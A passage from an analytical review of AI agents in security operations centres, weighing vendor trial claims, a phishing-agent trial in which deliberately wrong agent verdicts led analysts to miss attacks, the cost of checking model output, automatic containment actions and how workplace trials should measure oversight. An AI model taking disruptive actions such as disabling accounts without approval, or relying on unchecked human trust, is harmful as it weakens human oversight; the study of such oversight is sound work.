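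The Dropzone trial's headline of 22–29% higher accuracy is confusing because the scores in the table improved by only 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI explains on its *Beyond the Hype* page that the larger figures are for identifying the required actions. It also calls the data independent and free of vendor spin, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described the report in a press release as joint work with Dropzone. Similarly, Microsoft (2026) cites "independent" trials of its phishing agent, but gives the same 77% accuracy gain that Bono, a Microsoft employee, had reported.

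Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that both groups in the Dropzone trial were about equally confident, and takes this as a sign that the agent didn't cause over-reliance. Equal confidence doesn't show this, because detecting over-reliance requires seeing what analysts do when the agent is wrong.

Other evidence is weaker still. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that five of ten practitioners saved more than 10 minutes per investigation, but these practitioners already checked the system's output every day. *Machine Speed, Human Judgment* (Oppenheimer, 2026), a company blog post, describes a temporary SOC that Cisco and Splunk ran for a conference with more than 20,700 attendees. It reports that more than a dozen new analysts worked at the level of the second tier, which handles harder cases. The post shows how a vendor organised such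 a SOC, but it gives no comparison group, accuracy figures or count of missed attacks with which to judge how well the SOC worked.

### When the agent is wrong

Bono's trial is the most useful of these for studying over-reliance because it included deliberate mistakes in the agent's verdicts. Microsoft's agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono made some of its verdicts wrong and gave the false verdicts plausible explanations. One group saw the verdicts, one worked without the agent, and one got the emails in the agent's order without knowing why.

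When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of the same kind of email. Participants had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, but that trust made them much less likely to catch its mistakes.

Analysts weren't very good at catching false alarms either. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, and 48% of the unaided analysts made the same mistake. The difference could easily be chance. A SOC that tunes its model to err towards false alarms can't assume that people will catch most of them.

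Bono calculated the headline F1 score of 0.93 by assuming that the agent closed the emails it considered harmless and analysts saw only the rest, although participants actually reviewed all 25 emails. With an agent that is always right, analysts would see only malicious emails and couldn't raise a false alarm, but they would still reject 12% of the agent's correct warnings. The agent alone would score a perfect 1, so the analysts would make the result worse on these emails.

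Bono also calculated the results for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails. The share that a SOC detects is

s × c + (1 − s) × r

where s is the agent's detection rate, c is the share of its correct warnings that analysts confirm, and r is the share of its misses that they catch. With s = 0.80, c = 0.88 and r = 0.54, the result is 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81. If the agent closes emails by itself, r is zero and the SOC detects only 70%. Unaided analysts detected 79%.

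After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, finds it statistically insignificant and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. The trial compared groups of only 52 and 56 people, so it could have missed a real loss.

The formula also shows why a better model score may not help much. If analysts behave the same way, raising the agent's detection rate from 80% to 90% raises the combined rate only from 81% to 85%. But analysts may check less carefully when they see fewer mistakes.

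Bono argues that there is little point in having analysts review emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. A rough calculation suggests that the case against review is less clear. Of 1,000 reported emails, about 118 would be malicious at the rate in Bono's collection. An agent with 80% precision and recall would close 882 emails, including 24 malicious ones, and analysts would catch 13 of those. At 1.8 minutes per email, the review would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each attack found. (The paper labels this time as seconds, which is probably an error, since analysts would have to read 25 emails and their attachments in under a minute.) A SOC might decide that this is too much time to spend on every cleared email but worthwhile for those sent to people who approve payments.

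Wording can also affect trust. In Tariq and colleagues' email task, a confidently phrased answer had nearly five times the odds of being accepted. In the traffic task, GPT-4 led participants to correct a wrong answer 14 times and to abandon a right one five times. They also ignored its correct advice six times. Participants working with GPT-4 still did better on this task (F1 0.77) than GPT-4 alone (0.67) or people alone (0.65), unlike in Bono's trial. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether adding a person will help. AWS's human figures for SIR-Bench don't show this either, because they come from different cases.

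### Checking, local knowledge and permission

The time spent checking a model's work can outweigh the time the model saves. Suppose an investigation takes 20 minutes by hand. If the analyst spends eight minutes checking the model's result and has to redo one investigation in five by hand, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes. If checking takes 17 minutes because the model's report cites no log entries, the average is 21 minutes, which is slower than working without the model. Two models with the same benchmark score could differ in this way.

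An analyst may also know things that the model doesn't, such as the backup schedule or a clerk's travel plans. This knowledge can help the analyst make the right decision when the model's verdict is wrong, but only if they look closely enough to notice the problem. A new analyst or an outside monitoring company may not have it.

A model's authority to act matters most during containment. A model that can disable accounts might stop the intruder at the manufacturer within seconds, while one that can only recommend actions has to wait for approval. Thurner and colleagues' participants disagreed about automatic action. One analyst considered it too risky, and another argued that delay was worse because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is stronger for the clerk's account than for the file server.

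One participant's company, which has more than 150,000 employees, already lets a model handle part of the response to some alerts, including those for sign-ins from places too far apart to travel between in the time elapsed. Another manager asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" A SOC needs to decide this before it lets a model act, and it can't do so from a benchmark score.

### What analysts delegate and what tests measure

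The tasks that analysts most often give to a model are not the ones that researchers test most.

| Task | Evidence of use | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining commands and code | 42% of eSentire queries | Parts of AuditBench and CyberSOCEval |
| Writing and editing text | 22% of eSentire queries; practitioners rate reporting as feasible | SecRespond, which marks a report's findings but not its clarity or editing time |
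| Summarising threat intelligence | Almost all of the 25 practitioners find it helpful | CyberSOCEval, which asks questions about reports |
| Deciding whether an alert is real | About 4% of eSentire queries ask for a verdict of this kind | SIR-Bench, ALERT-BENCH and SIABench's alert set |
| Planning or carrying out a response | Some automation, but many practitioners object | SecRespond and the simulated-recovery tests |

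This mismatch arises partly because the eSentire analysts used a chatbot in 2023 and early 2024, whereas the newer tests cover agents that can search logs. Testing such agents before SOCs rely on them makes sense, but the tests usually leave out the analyst. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions, yet ALERT-BENCH scores the agent's verdict before anyone has reviewed it.

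The most common task, explaining what a command does, would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run commands with known effects, ask a model to explain them, and check whether it mentions any dangerous effect, such as the creation of a hidden scheduled task. They could then test whether analysts reach the right verdict more often with the explanations than without them. This would also show whether a fluent explanation that omits the dangerous effect is worse than no explanation.

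### What a workplace trial should record

A trial in a working SOC could compare analysts without a model, with a general model and with a defence-specialised one, using the same harness for both models. Random assignment matters because volunteers may be unusually keen. Randomising alerts rather than analysts gives more comparisons, but analysts may apply what they learn from the model to alerts they handle without it. Tariq and colleagues' participants improved during the email task whichever condition they started in.

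Missed attacks are the hardest to count, since nobody knows about them at the time. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts won't find many. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a review of 500 has a 61% chance of finding none (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The SOC would therefore need harmless staged attacks mixed in with its normal work. With 100 in each group, the difference between detection rates of 80% and 90% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so several SOCs might have to take part. Staged attacks would also let researchers include wrong model verdicts, as Bono did, without hiding a real intrusion from the analysts.

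Evaluators should report both the number of false alarms the model raises and the number that remain after an analyst has checked them. The first measures how much work the model creates, and the second measures how often that work leads to a wrong decision. They should also report the time spent on each.

In staged attacks, researchers know when the intruder first got in, so they can measure time to containment from that moment. They should stop timing when the intruder can no longer use the account or machine, not when someone closes the alert. If they also record when the analyst decided, when a manager approved and when the action took effect, they can tell whether the model or the approval process caused a delay. The results must include attacks that nobody contained, because leaving them out could make a careless group look fast.

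Harmful actions include disabling a legitimate account, isolating a healthy server and deleting evidence. The record should list who or what proposed each action, who approved it, how long the disruption lasted and whether staff could reverse it. It should also include harmful proposals that an analyst stopped, since these would cause real damage if the SOC later removed the human check.

Finally, the SOC should keep the model's original output alongside the analyst's final version. Few corrections might mean that the model was good or that nobody was checking, and some corrections replace a right answer with a wrong one. Independent experts should grade a sample of both versions without knowing which is which. They should repeat this over several months, because the gradual loss of care that practitioners fear wouldn't show up in a one-hour experiment. In *Non Disruptive Disruption*, two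 researchers spent six months inside a company's SOC. Observers like these could also note when analysts stop opening the evidence.
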